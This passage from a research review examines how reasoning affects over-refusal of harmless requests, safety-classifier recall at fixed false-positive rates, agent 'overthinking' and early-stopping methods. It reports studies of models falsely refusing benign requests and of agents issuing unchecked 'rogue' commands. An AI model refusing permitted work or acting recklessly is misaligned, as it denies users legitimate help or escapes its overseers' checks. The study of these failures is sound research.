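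Later work suggests that the wording of the refusals explains part of this gain. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on different versions of the same 256 safety examples. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered harmless XSTest requests:

| Response to harmful requests in the training data | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| Refusal, then explanation | 39% |
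| Refusal only | 48% |
| Explanation, then refusal | 60% |
| Explanation only | 71% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% |

In the last row, adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each explanation cut the share of harmless requests answered from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Kim and Kim conclude that models learn to associate a fixed opening with superficially risky words, such as "kill" or "shoot", and then use it for harmless requests containing the same words. Si and colleagues' reflection training replaced the standard refusal at the start of the response with varied text. This change could have reduced false refusals even if the model did not reason any better about the request.

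To test reasoning more directly, Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts without retraining the models. Across four models, three kinds of training data and two sets of harmless requests, the share of requests the models answered changed by between −8 and +5 percentage points, with no consistent direction. These results don't rule out a benefit from real deliberation, because the phrase is a less demanding instruction than the earlier study's prompt to reflect on the request, and models fine-tuned on a small set of ordinary responses may not have reasoned much.

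Neither study tested models trained to reason or compared long chains of thought with short ones. The studies show that reasoning before responding doesn't always increase refusals, but they don't show what happens when a reasoning model thinks for longer.

### Does the chain only confirm an early verdict?

Longer thinking can change a refusal only if the model is still undecided when it starts thinking. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that the model has often already decided, and that its reasoning about safety tends to be a "rubber stamp" for the response it was going to give anyway. Given an ambiguous request, a model should consider both the harmful and the harmless interpretations before deciding. They argue that it often avoids the harmful interpretation altogether and refuses by default instead.

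To test this, they gave 1,000 harmful requests to four open reasoning models and used an automatic classifier to score how harmful each chain of thought and final answer was. Most chains stayed harmless throughout. When a chain became harmful, the answer was more likely to be harmful too.

This shows that models rarely explore a harmful idea and then reject it. It does not show that they had already decided, because harmful chains would also tend to produce harmful answers if the chain determined the answer. The test used only clearly harmful requests, so it shows little about how models handle the ambiguous requests that cause false refusals.

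Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ran a better test in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They had four open reasoning models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, some of them borderline, and then generate five final responses from each chain. Responses that followed the same chain were much more alike than responses that followed different chains for the same request, which would not happen if whether to refuse were settled before the reasoning began. For some requests, one chain consistently led to refusal and another to compliance.

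The researchers then took the requests where the chain had made the most difference and looked for the point at which the outcome became fixed. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences usually determined the outcome, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b, which had learned to reason about written safety policies, the outcome developed more gradually.

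The idea that reasoning only justifies an early decision therefore fits some models better than others. In the distilled model, the opening sentences may already determine whether it refuses, and most of the chain may only elaborate on that decision, so a longer chain would probably change few refusals. In gpt-oss-20b, later reasoning could still affect the decision, but it could do so in either direction, so more reasoning would not necessarily lead to more refusals.

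### Agents that plan instead of acting

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running a program, and reading the results. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that repair real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Unlike most of the field, they define overthinking as an agent relying on its own predictions instead of getting feedback from its environment, regardless of how long its chain of thought is.

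They describe three patterns:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent makes increasingly elaborate plans but carries out little of them.
- In rogue actions, it issues several dependent commands at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In premature disengagement, it stops because it predicts success or failure without checking.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored the log of each run for overthinking, from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell it whether the repair had worked. Four experts also scored 20 of the logs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. The study covers 19 models. The number of runs is 4,018 in its abstract but 3,908 in its results section.

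Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Among reasoning models, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Reasoning models also scored higher on average (3.5) than conventional models (2.2).

This correlation does not show that overthinking caused the failures. Less capable models could both fail more often and get higher overthinking scores, and smaller models did have higher scores. Failures could also cause overthinking. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models fall back on internal reasoning after repeated failed attempts to interact with their environment. The judge was not given the final outcome, but the log included error messages and failed attempts, which may have influenced its scores.

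Comparing runs of the same model on the same problems removes differences in model capability and problem difficulty. At low effort, o1 solved 21.0% of the problems. When the researchers ran it twice on each problem and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. The score therefore helps predict which of two attempts will succeed. A high score could still be a symptom of a failing attempt rather than its cause, because an agent that goes wrong early has more reason to make elaborate plans or give up.

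The format an agent uses to issue commands can also affect its success rate and overthinking score. When o1 at high effort used its built-in tool-calling format instead of writing commands as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. An awkward interface can apparently cause both failure and behaviour that looks like overthinking. On a separate test of tool use, the built-in format raised o1's success only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement.

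The study's own evidence on thinking time contradicts the idea that more thinking delays action. At high effort, o1 solved 29.1% of the problems, compared with 21.0% at low effort, and its average overthinking score was slightly lower (2.43 compared with 2.77). The low-effort score is 35% higher according to the text, but only about 14% higher when calculated from these averages, which is a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

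Even a high score would not necessarily mean that an agent was too cautious, because the score combines analysis paralysis, which is a form of delay, with reckless behavior, such as issuing five commands without checking the first. It therefore can't show whether more thinking makes an agent hesitate. In more recent tool-use experiments by Dong and colleagues, several models became more willing to act with thinking on, but those experiments used isolated questions and did not follow an agent through a task. A direct test would run one agent on the same software problems at several effort levels and count the steps it takes before it first edits the code or runs a test.

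## How can lost recall be recovered?

If reasoning has only shifted a classifier's scores downward, a lower threshold restores the lost recall. But if reasoning has given some false positives higher scores than many true positives, no threshold can recover those true positives without also admitting the false positives, so the operator has to change the ranking. The simplest way is to score cases with thinking off. Averaging the scores from both modes gives about the same recall as thinking off under a strict limit on false positives, and keeps the accuracy that thinking adds.

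Some losses have both causes. In the toxicity study by Atil and colleagues, a chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's recall from 85% to 71%. Lowering the threshold enough to restore the original false positive rate would raise recall only to about 80%, assuming the scores for toxic and non-toxic text follow bell curves of equal width.

### Setting a threshold

An operator can set a threshold in four steps:

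1. Collect token scores. Run the classifier on labelled cases that played no part in its training, with the same prompt, thinking mode and effort as in real use. Record the score of each case, not just the verdict.
2. Choose a target, which is either the highest acceptable FPR or the relative cost of misses and false alarms.
3. Set the cut. With 1,000 harmless messages and a 1% limit, sort their scores from highest to lowest and flag only messages that score above the eleventh.
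4. Check the cut on fresh labelled data, since the first sample may have been unusually easy or hard.

The first step matters because a verdict doesn't rank the cases that receive the same answer. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), models judged answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Gemma 3's yes-or-no verdicts had an area under the ROC curve of 0.703, compared with 0.848 for its probability of "yes". For Qwen2.5, the figures were 0.582 and 0.873. Wang, Zhang and Choi similarly found that when models graded responses, averaging all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, beat taking the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

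A cutoff that allows exactly ten false alarms among 1,000 harmless messages will have a false-alarm rate above 1% on new data about half the time. To be 95% sure of staying below 1%, the operator can allow only four. In the earlier bell-curve example, allowing four instead of ten would lower recall from about 59% to about 50%. More labelled harmless messages would reduce this loss of recall.

The labelled cases must also resemble the live ones, because the same threshold can produce very different FPRs on different kinds of text. *UniGuard* (2026) found that a small guardrail's confidence threshold, tuned on development data, did not work reliably on new kinds of input, such as the actions of AI agents, until the researchers added a training objective for calibration. Changing the prompt also requires a new threshold, since even the capitalization of the labels can shift the scores.

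### When misses and false alarms have different costs

An operator who knows the cost of each kind of error can calculate the threshold directly. Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

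If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a message is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, a message with a 30% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 0.7 if flagged and 1.2 if passed. The operator should therefore flag it, though the default threshold of 0.5 would let it through.

This rule works only if the scores are calibrated. If 10% of the messages that score 0.3 are harmful, flagging one has an expected loss of 0.9, versus 0.4 for passing it, so the rule is wrong to flag them. An FPR limit doesn't require calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

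A classifier can be good at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones and still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, gave many wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence. Calibration also depends on how common harmful messages are. If a model is calibrated on a test set where half the messages are harmful, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only 10% in traffic where one message in ten is harmful.

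Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant, can correct general overconfidence. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, it cut the calibration error of a guardrail that outputs only a label from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guardrail in the same study scored 99.8% of cases at 0 or 1. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 would then produce almost the same decisions, so using the cost rule to adjust the threshold would change few of them.

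Operators can skip calibration by trying every possible threshold on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest total error, weighted by how serious each kind of mistake is. The data must have a realistic share of harmful messages, or the operator must reweight it to match one.

### Moving the criterion inside the model

Dong and colleagues tried to change how readily models decide to use a tool (a "yes" answer) by altering the models themselves. Their first method was activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it generates an answer. To find the vector, they trained a simple classifier to predict the model's own yes and no answers from its activations. They chose the steering strength that lowered the criterion most while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value.

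On When2Call, steering moved all five models in the main test towards acting. It raised Mistral-Small-24B's tool-call rate from 37% to 55% and lowered its c from 0.39 to −0.13. The shift for phi-4 was tiny and disappeared when the researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the examples and measured the shift on the other. Across 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four also passed the checks against random and unrelated directions.

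The second method was distillation. The researchers trained copies of four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of their steered versions, which made the shift permanent. These are the results on questions from FLIPACT that the copies had not seen in training, where a positive τ means reluctance to act:

| Model | τ before | τ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
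| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 65% | 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | 2.17 | 0.30 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 | 0.19 | 59% | 62% |

Discrimination did not change significantly in any of the four models. All of them started out too reluctant to act, so pushing them towards acting made them more accurate. With a d′ of 1.5 and equal numbers of both kinds of case, accuracy peaks at 77.3% when c is 0 and drops to 74.7% when c is 0.5 or −0.5. Lowering c by 0.5 therefore raises accuracy by 2.7 points for a model that starts at 0.5, but lowers it by 2.7 points for one that starts at 0 and by 6.6 for one that starts at −0.5. Qwen3-8B doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it went from very reluctant to almost equally eager, which should have left its accuracy about the same.

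On six other benchmarks, the distilled models also became more willing to act. Average accuracy on the two kinds of case always rose, by up to six points, when a model had been too reluctant on a benchmark. When it had been too eager, accuracy usually fell by up to four points or stayed about the same, but Mistral-Small-24B lost about ten points on one benchmark.

The direction of steering should therefore depend on the task. Across five models and five benchmarks, steering towards acting lowered accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations. When Dong and colleagues used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, accuracy fell in only one.

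Adding a constant to the log-odds of the answer word is simpler than steering and worked just as well in 19 of 20 combinations where the model answered with a fixed word. This is the same as moving the threshold on the word's token score. Steering is therefore mainly useful where there is no such score to adjust, for example when a model writes a tool call in free text.

It is unclear whether steering works on reasoning models, because nearly all of these experiments ran with thinking off. For the one model among the 16 that always thinks, a version of Qwen3-30B, no tested steering strength kept d′ stable.

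Poor discrimination needs a different kind of training. When Dong and colleagues trained the four models on correct answers instead, discrimination improved and accuracy on new FLIPACT questions rose by 17 to 24 points. The gain did not carry over to other benchmarks.

### Averaging scores from both modes

When many false positives receive high confidence scores, a second score can help separate them from the true positives. Chegini and colleagues ran each case with thinking on and off and averaged the two token scores. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% with thinking off, 70.6% with thinking on and 79.2% with the averaged score.

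Three invented messages show how an average can beat both of its parts:

| Message | Thinking off | Thinking on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Harmless, misjudged with thinking on | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Harmless, misjudged with thinking off | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Each mode alone ranks one of the harmless messages above the harmful one. Averaging the two scores ranks the harmful message first, because a false alarm needs a high score in both modes to stay at the top. Averaging also limits the effect of polarisation, because thinking-on scores of 0.99 and 0.999 contribute almost the same amount. The thinking-off score therefore determines the order among cases that the chain of thought has flagged with near certainty.

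The method fails when both modes make the same mistake, or when thinking leads the model to wrongly clear a harmful message. A message that scores 0.95 with thinking off and 0.01 with thinking on averages 0.48, which is lower than the average for the misjudged message in the second row.

Chegini and colleagues write that the average consistently matches or beats the better mode, based on hallucination detection. Their results for safety detection are less favourable. This is recall at 1% FPR for the five conventional models:

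| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

With averaging, recall was slightly higher than with thinking off in three models and lower in two. All of these differences are small enough to be noise. Averaging recovered most of the recall lost to thinking, but an operator who cares only about recall at 1% FPR could have got the same result by turning thinking off.

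Averaging has the advantage of also preserving accuracy at the default threshold. Across the five models, accuracy was 74.6% with thinking off, 77.2% with thinking on and 77.9% with the average. Averaging makes most sense for an operator who doesn't know in advance whether thinking will help, as on CovidQA, or hurt, as on most of the safety test sets. The drawback is that every case needs a full chain of thought and a second run.

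### Asking the model to be certain

Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only if their certainty met a set threshold, which ranged from 60% to 99%. With thinking on and a 90% threshold, recall on ToxicChat at 1% FPR rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate can rise only if the ranking improves, even though this looks like an instruction to raise the criterion. The demand for certainty may have led the model to conclude that doubtful safe messages were safe, which would remove them from the top of the ranking.

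The certainty prompt helped less with thinking off, but thinking off still gave better recall overall. In the main experiment on ToxicChat, with thinking off and no certainty prompt, QwQ-32B caught 49.7% and K2-Think caught 49.4%. K2-Think did better than this with thinking on and the certainty prompt.

Part of the improvement may come from choosing the best of several certainty percentages after seeing the results. An operator can avoid this by choosing the wording on one set of labelled cases and measuring recall on another. A model told to be 90% certain may be right much less than 90% of the time, so the percentage has no reliable meaning.

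### Scoring before the explanation

A classifier can give its verdict before explaining it, so the explanation can't affect the score. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a family of guardrail models from Alibaba whose verdict and confidence come from the first word they generate. They write an explanation only if someone asks for one.

The explanation seems to do little harm to the first score. In the two-label experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues, ranking by the first label gave 72.7 on DL19 and 22.0 on BRIGHT, while the same model trained to write only a label scored 71.2 and 23.5.

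This arrangement suits operators who need a reason for each block. But the explanation comes after the score, so it can't correct a mistaken score and may only justify the verdict. Recall should be close to the thinking-off level because the score doesn't depend on a chain of thought, but neither study measured recall at a fixed FPR.

### Sampling several chains

Averaging over several chains of thought keeps the reasoning and restores some of the uncertainty that is lost in a single chain. In the earlier example, the model flags 150 safe messages in 10% of its chains. Suppose it writes eight chains per message and the operator requires at least four to end in "unsafe". The system will then flag fewer than one of the 150 on average, instead of 15. If 60% of chains flag a harmful message, the system will catch it 83% of the time.

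Sampling several chains can't remove a false alarm that recurs in nearly all of them, and such errors may be common. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, two chains for the same input led to different verdicts for only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images.

The evidence for sampling comes from measures other than recall. Averaging eight chains improved document ranking in the study by Jedidi and colleagues. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better as the number of samples grew. Neither result shows how much recall a safety classifier would regain at 1% FPR, and eight chains take about eight times as much compute as one.

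The length of a single chain may also help identify false alarms. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared false alarms with correct "yes" answers to questions about images. Uncertainty about the answer word distinguished them poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.49 on one test and 0.66 on another. Chain length reached 0.71 on both, because false alarms tended to follow longer chains. An operator could lower the scores of cases with unusually long chains, though nobody has tested whether this restores recall under a strict FPR limit.

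### Thinking only about doubtful cases

A two-stage classifier scores every input with thinking off, then runs a slower check only on inputs whose first score is uncertain. Under a strict false positive rate (FPR) limit, these are the inputs that score near or above the operating threshold, which may be far from 0.5.

The toy test set of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages shows what this could achieve. With a 1% limit, recall was 50% with thinking off and 30% with thinking on. Suppose the two modes overlap as follows:

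| Score with thinking off | Harmful messages | Of these, flagged with thinking on | Harmless messages | Of these, flagged with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 50 | 47 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 26 | 70 | 5 |
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 920 | 6 |

If the operator rechecks only the 160 messages that score at least 0.5 and flags those the model still judges harmful after thinking, the system catches 73 harmful messages with nine false alarms, for a recall of 73% at an FPR of 0.9%. It misses 12 harmful messages in the bottom row that the model would have caught with thinking, because they score below 0.5 and are never rechecked.

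The result depends on the two modes making different mistakes, but the available counts show substantial overlap. Chegini and colleagues found that the original Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged the same 390 safe texts in both modes. If the counts cover all the safe texts, that is 4.6% of them, so requiring both modes to agree at the default threshold would leave the false-alarm rate well above a 1% limit. This overlap may also explain why averaging barely helped this model.

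Different kinds of classifier may complement each other better than similar ones. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), two unrelated classifiers shared only 23% of their errors. In the study's direct measurements of missed attacks, sending fewer cases to the last stage saved computation but let more attacks through. However, the paper does not describe any of its stages as a reasoning model.

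*GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter guardrail with an 8-billion-parameter one. When the share of prompts sent to the larger model rose from 43% to 62%, F1 on prompts rose from 77.4 to 81.1. This shows that consulting a second model can help, but not how much recall remains at a fixed false positive rate or whether reasoning contributed.

In a system that rechecks doubtful cases, the first model must at least give its mistakes doubtful scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) goes too far in arguing that such systems depend entirely on the first model's calibration, because an operator can use labelled data to choose which scores to recheck, and then only their order matters. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, setting aside the least confident half of cases cut the label-only guardrail's error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. The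 study suggests passing the doubtful cases to a reasoning model or a person, but does not test how either would handle them.

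## Can stopping earlier or training for shorter reasoning help?

Stopping a model early saves computation, but little evidence shows that it improves accuracy. In the most direct test so far, a detector meant to catch models about to abandon a right answer stopped more good chains than bad ones, and accuracy fell. Training has produced small gains. Voting over several chains has produced larger ones but takes more computation. No study of these methods has measured recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR), so it is unknown whether any of them would restore a classifier's lost recall.

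### Budgets and stopping signals

The simplest control is a fixed token budget for every question, but the best budget varies by question. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 problems by difficulty, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest.

Other methods decide when to stop while the model is reasoning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, describe their common design. At certain points in the chain, a check estimates whether the model has reasoned enough. If so, the method inserts the marker that ends the thought and the model answers. The checks use different evidence:

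- Some force a provisional answer at each point and stop when it no longer changes. Each provisional answer costs tokens, which makes this expensive for programming tasks, where an answer averages about 600 tokens.
- Some use the model's confidence over the next few words, or briefly ask it whether it has enough to answer.
- Some feed the model's internal activations to a small trained classifier. This adds almost no tokens, but the classifier may not work on other models or tasks.

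Forcing a model to stop reasoning early can have side effects. Nguyen and colleagues tested five reasoning models and found that some kept reasoning in the answer itself, and that some correct answers came from chains of thought that did not yet justify them.

In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared learned stopping rules with fixed budgets. They used calibration data to limit the share of questions that full reasoning would get right but early stopping would get wrong. Neither approach consistently saved more tokens across four models and five benchmarks. On mathematics problems with Qwen3 models and a 5% limit, the learned rule saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more tokens than a fixed budget, but its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning.

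Zhou and colleagues report that a stopping rule based on hesitation words, changing answers and falling confidence kept 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computation. If that means 60% of their 16,000-token maximum, a fixed budget does about as well, since R1-32B scored 53.8%, or 96% of its peak, at 8,000 tokens.

### Reversals prevented and corrections lost

A stopping rule raises accuracy only if it prevents more harmful reversals than late corrections. The counts that Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) report in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* show why this is difficult. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write eight chains for each of 367 MATH-500 problems and forced an answer every 512 tokens. The table scales their counts to 1,000 chains. "Early" means at one of the checkpoints in the first 2,048 tokens.

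| Early answers | Final answer | Chains | Effect of stopping at an early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | Wrong | 34 | Can save a right answer |
| Never right | Right | 85 | Loses a right answer |
| Right at least once | Right | 677 | Saves tokens, but loses the answer if it is wrong at that moment |
| Never right | Wrong | 204 | Saves tokens |

Suppose a rule stops 60% of the chains in the first row while their answer is right, which saves about 20 answers. If it also stops 40% of the chains in the second row, it loses 34 answers and accuracy falls. If it stops only 20% of them, it loses 17, for a net gain of three answers, or 0.3 percentage points. To break even, the rule must be 2.5 times as likely to stop a chain that is about to go wrong as one that is about to find the right answer. This assumes that it never spoils an answer in the third row.

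Even a perfect stopping rule could gain only 3.4 points here. Caldarella and colleagues found harmful-overthinking rates of 20% to 33% on harder tests, which implies much more room for improvement. However, they forced an answer after every step, and checking that often catches more answers that are right only briefly. Zhou, Rong and Lin saw a small effect of this kind. They found five reversals in 240 chains when they checked every 512 tokens, and seven in the same chains when they checked every 256. A real stopping rule would have trouble recognizing a right answer that the model reached by luck and held for one step.

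A further experiment measured the risk of continuing from a right answer, without preselecting chains that went wrong. The researchers took 379 points at which the small model had a right answer and generated four new continuations from each. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In the larger sample of eight chains per problem, ten problems accounted for 40% of the reversals.

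### Comparing the current answer with the final one

Many probes predict whether a chain will end in a right answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin show that an operator cannot decide when to stop from this prediction alone. For example, two chains may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. Stopping helps if the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right, but hurts if it has only a 25% chance.

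They call the chance that the current answer is right the commitment, π, and the chance that the final answer will be right the verdict, Φ. The expected gain in accuracy from stopping at step *t* is

π_t − Φ_t = −(expected sum of all later changes in π)

If further reasoning will on balance make the current answer worse, π is higher than Φ by exactly that amount. The forecast of the final verdict has no predictable direction, because if a forecaster could foresee that an estimate of 60% would fall to 50%, the correct estimate would already be 50%. A steady forecast is therefore not evidence that continued reasoning is harmless.

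The model's current answer alone is not enough to decide when to stop, either. At 90 of the points where the model had a right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence that claimed an error and proposed a wrong answer. The model was right 32.2% of the time when they forced it to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when they let it continue, almost the same as without the false hint (94.4%). A rule that stopped the model as soon as its answer changed would have kept the wrong answer.

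The researchers also found that some falling accuracy curves are misleading. Such curves include only the chains still running at each length, and chains for easy problems tend to finish first. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the small model's running chains fell by 8.3 points. The chains that kept running became more accurate, which raised the average by 8.5 points, but the finished chains, which were more often right, dropped out and lowered it by 16.8. The same pattern appeared in every setting where the curve fell. This effect cannot explain the decline that Ghosal and colleagues measured, because they kept every chain running.

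### An alarm for coming reversals

Zhou, Rong and Lin then built an alarm to predict reversals. It reads the model's activations at layer 21 of 28, mostly at the ends of paragraphs. A simple classifier uses these activations to estimate whether the model's answer would be right if it were forced to answer at that point, and a small neural network predicts how that estimate will change next. The alarm adds up the predicted changes, and when the total fall passes a threshold, it stops the chain and uses the answer from the last checkpoint. The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of good chains in the development data exceeded it.

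They wrote down their criteria for success before running the experiments, in a dated internal plan rather than a public registry. One criterion required at least 30 reversals from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 10 of its 367 chains contained one. As planned, they then moved to a 7-billion-parameter model and harder problems, where they found 9 in 262 chains.

Another criterion concerned the alarm itself. At some threshold, it had to recover at least half the accuracy lost to reversals, stop no more than 10% of good chains, and save at least 15% of tokens without lowering overall accuracy. No threshold met this criterion for either model. The table gives the results on held-out chains at the threshold chosen in advance:

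| Stopping rule | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Alarm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Two forced answers in a row agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |
| Perfect rule that knows the right answer | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |

The smaller model's held-out set had 110 chains, including two reversals. The alarm missed both and stopped about 10 of the 79 good chains. Two of those no longer gave the right answer, and the alarm also cut off one late correction, for a loss of three right answers. On the larger model's 80 chains, the alarm caught one of two reversals and stopped 7 of the 50 good chains, for a net loss of three right answers.

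Two reversals per model are too few to show much about how well such an alarm could detect them. The experiment does show how much harm false alarms do when reversals are rare. The perfect rule gained only two answers per model, though it also saved 39% of the tokens.

None of the practical stopping rules in the study raised accuracy while using fewer tokens, across 44 configurations for the smaller model and 21 for the larger. The rule that stops when answers agree may do better with more frequent checks. Published versions check about ten times as often as this experiment did.

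### Several chains and a vote

Ghosal and colleagues also tested their proposal to split the tokens among several independent chains and take a majority vote. With 16,000 tokens per problem on GSM-8K, enough for about 40 chains of normal length, voting raised their smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over its default, to roughly 92%.

A single chain stretched to that length did much worse, but a fairer comparison is with the model's best single-chain result, 87.3%. Voting scored about five points higher than that but used about 15 times as many tokens.

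In the replays by Zhou, Rong and Lin, the only reliable gains in accuracy also came from sampling several chains, which took three to five times as much compute. Voting among the forced answers within one chain did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 77.3% to 71.8%, probably because the vote included answers forced before the model had finished working out the problem.

### Training models to reason differently

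Training can change how a model reasons, so its reasoning doesn't have to be interrupted. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) first counted how often six signs of unproductive reasoning appeared in 960 chains on AIME 2024 problems: repetition, hedging, abandoned approaches, contradictions, recalculation of the same numbers, and unusual length.

Because wrong chains tend to be longer, the researchers also compared right and wrong chains of similar length. Recalculation was the best remaining predictor of failure. Among the shortest fifth of chains, it occurred 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong chains and 4.9 times in right ones, and a difference remained in every length group except the longest. Contradictions were a weaker signal, and hedging was about equally common in right and wrong chains. But each group mixed different problems, so hard problems could cause both the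 recalculation and the errors.

The training method DASH builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how the attempt compares with the others. If the model finds the right answer and then abandons it, GRPO discourages the whole attempt, including the part that found the answer.

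DASH divides each chain wherever the model gives an answer. Suppose the model reaches the right answer, 220, confirms it twice, and then changes it to 198. The reasoning that led to 220 gets weak positive credit. Both confirmations get positive credit, the second less than the first, and the reasoning that led to 198 gets negative credit. The method needs no human labels for individual steps, but it needs a known right answer and a model that gives answers along the way.

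The table compares DASH with other ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter model. DR-GRPO is a version of GRPO that removes a length-related bias, and the brevity bonus rewards short correct chains.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
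| DR-GRPO | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

Adding DASH to DR-GRPO made the model abandon approaches 41% less often and raised average accuracy by 1.3 points, while response length barely changed (+0.03%). The accuracy gain is small, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points, despite the claim in the study's conclusion that DASH did best on that test. Adding DASH to ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy by 0.5 points for this model and by 1.5 and 4.1 points for two others. The brevity bonus did not improve on GRPO, so in this experiment the kind of reasoning that training encouraged mattered more than how short the chains were.

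Reasoning is easier to shorten when the extra length is merely wasteful. In *Stop Overthinking*, Liu and Li (2026) worked with Rank-K, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons about a list of documents before ranking them. They sampled 16 chains for each of 50,000 searches. For each search, they kept the chains that were shorter than average and ranked the documents at least as well as average, then chose the shortest of these. They fine-tuned the same model on the resulting set of about 11,000 examples.

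| First-stage search system | Tokens before | Tokens after | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 2,100 | 1,322 | 52.5 | 52.3 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 2,426 | 1,607 | 64.2 | 64.0 |

Retraining shortened the model's reasoning chains by 34% to 37%, which saved computation, with almost no change in average ranking quality. The original model often rechecked a finished ranking and returned to the same order, and the retrained model did this less.

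### Developers' advice on effort settings

Developers mostly recommend testing several effort levels. In its current documentation page, *Effort*, Anthropic advises users of its newest models to run an "effort sweep" on their own evaluations instead of reusing settings from an earlier model. The default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and high for the other models. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that gains above high are uneven and that the highest level often adds only a little. The page mentions overthinking only for Claude Opus 4.7, saying that maximum effort can cause it on some less demanding or structured-output tasks.

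Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for classification, with medium effort as the starting point for most work and low effort for simple, high-volume requests. Users can also turn off the model's thinking at high effort or below, so they can compare the model with and without it.

As a simpler test, Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* suggests running a regular task at the default effort level, then one level lower, and comparing the results. For agents, this does not isolate the effect of longer thinking, because effort also affects how many files the model reads, which tools it uses and how many steps it takes (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). These other effects do not arise with a classifier that only reads a message and answers.

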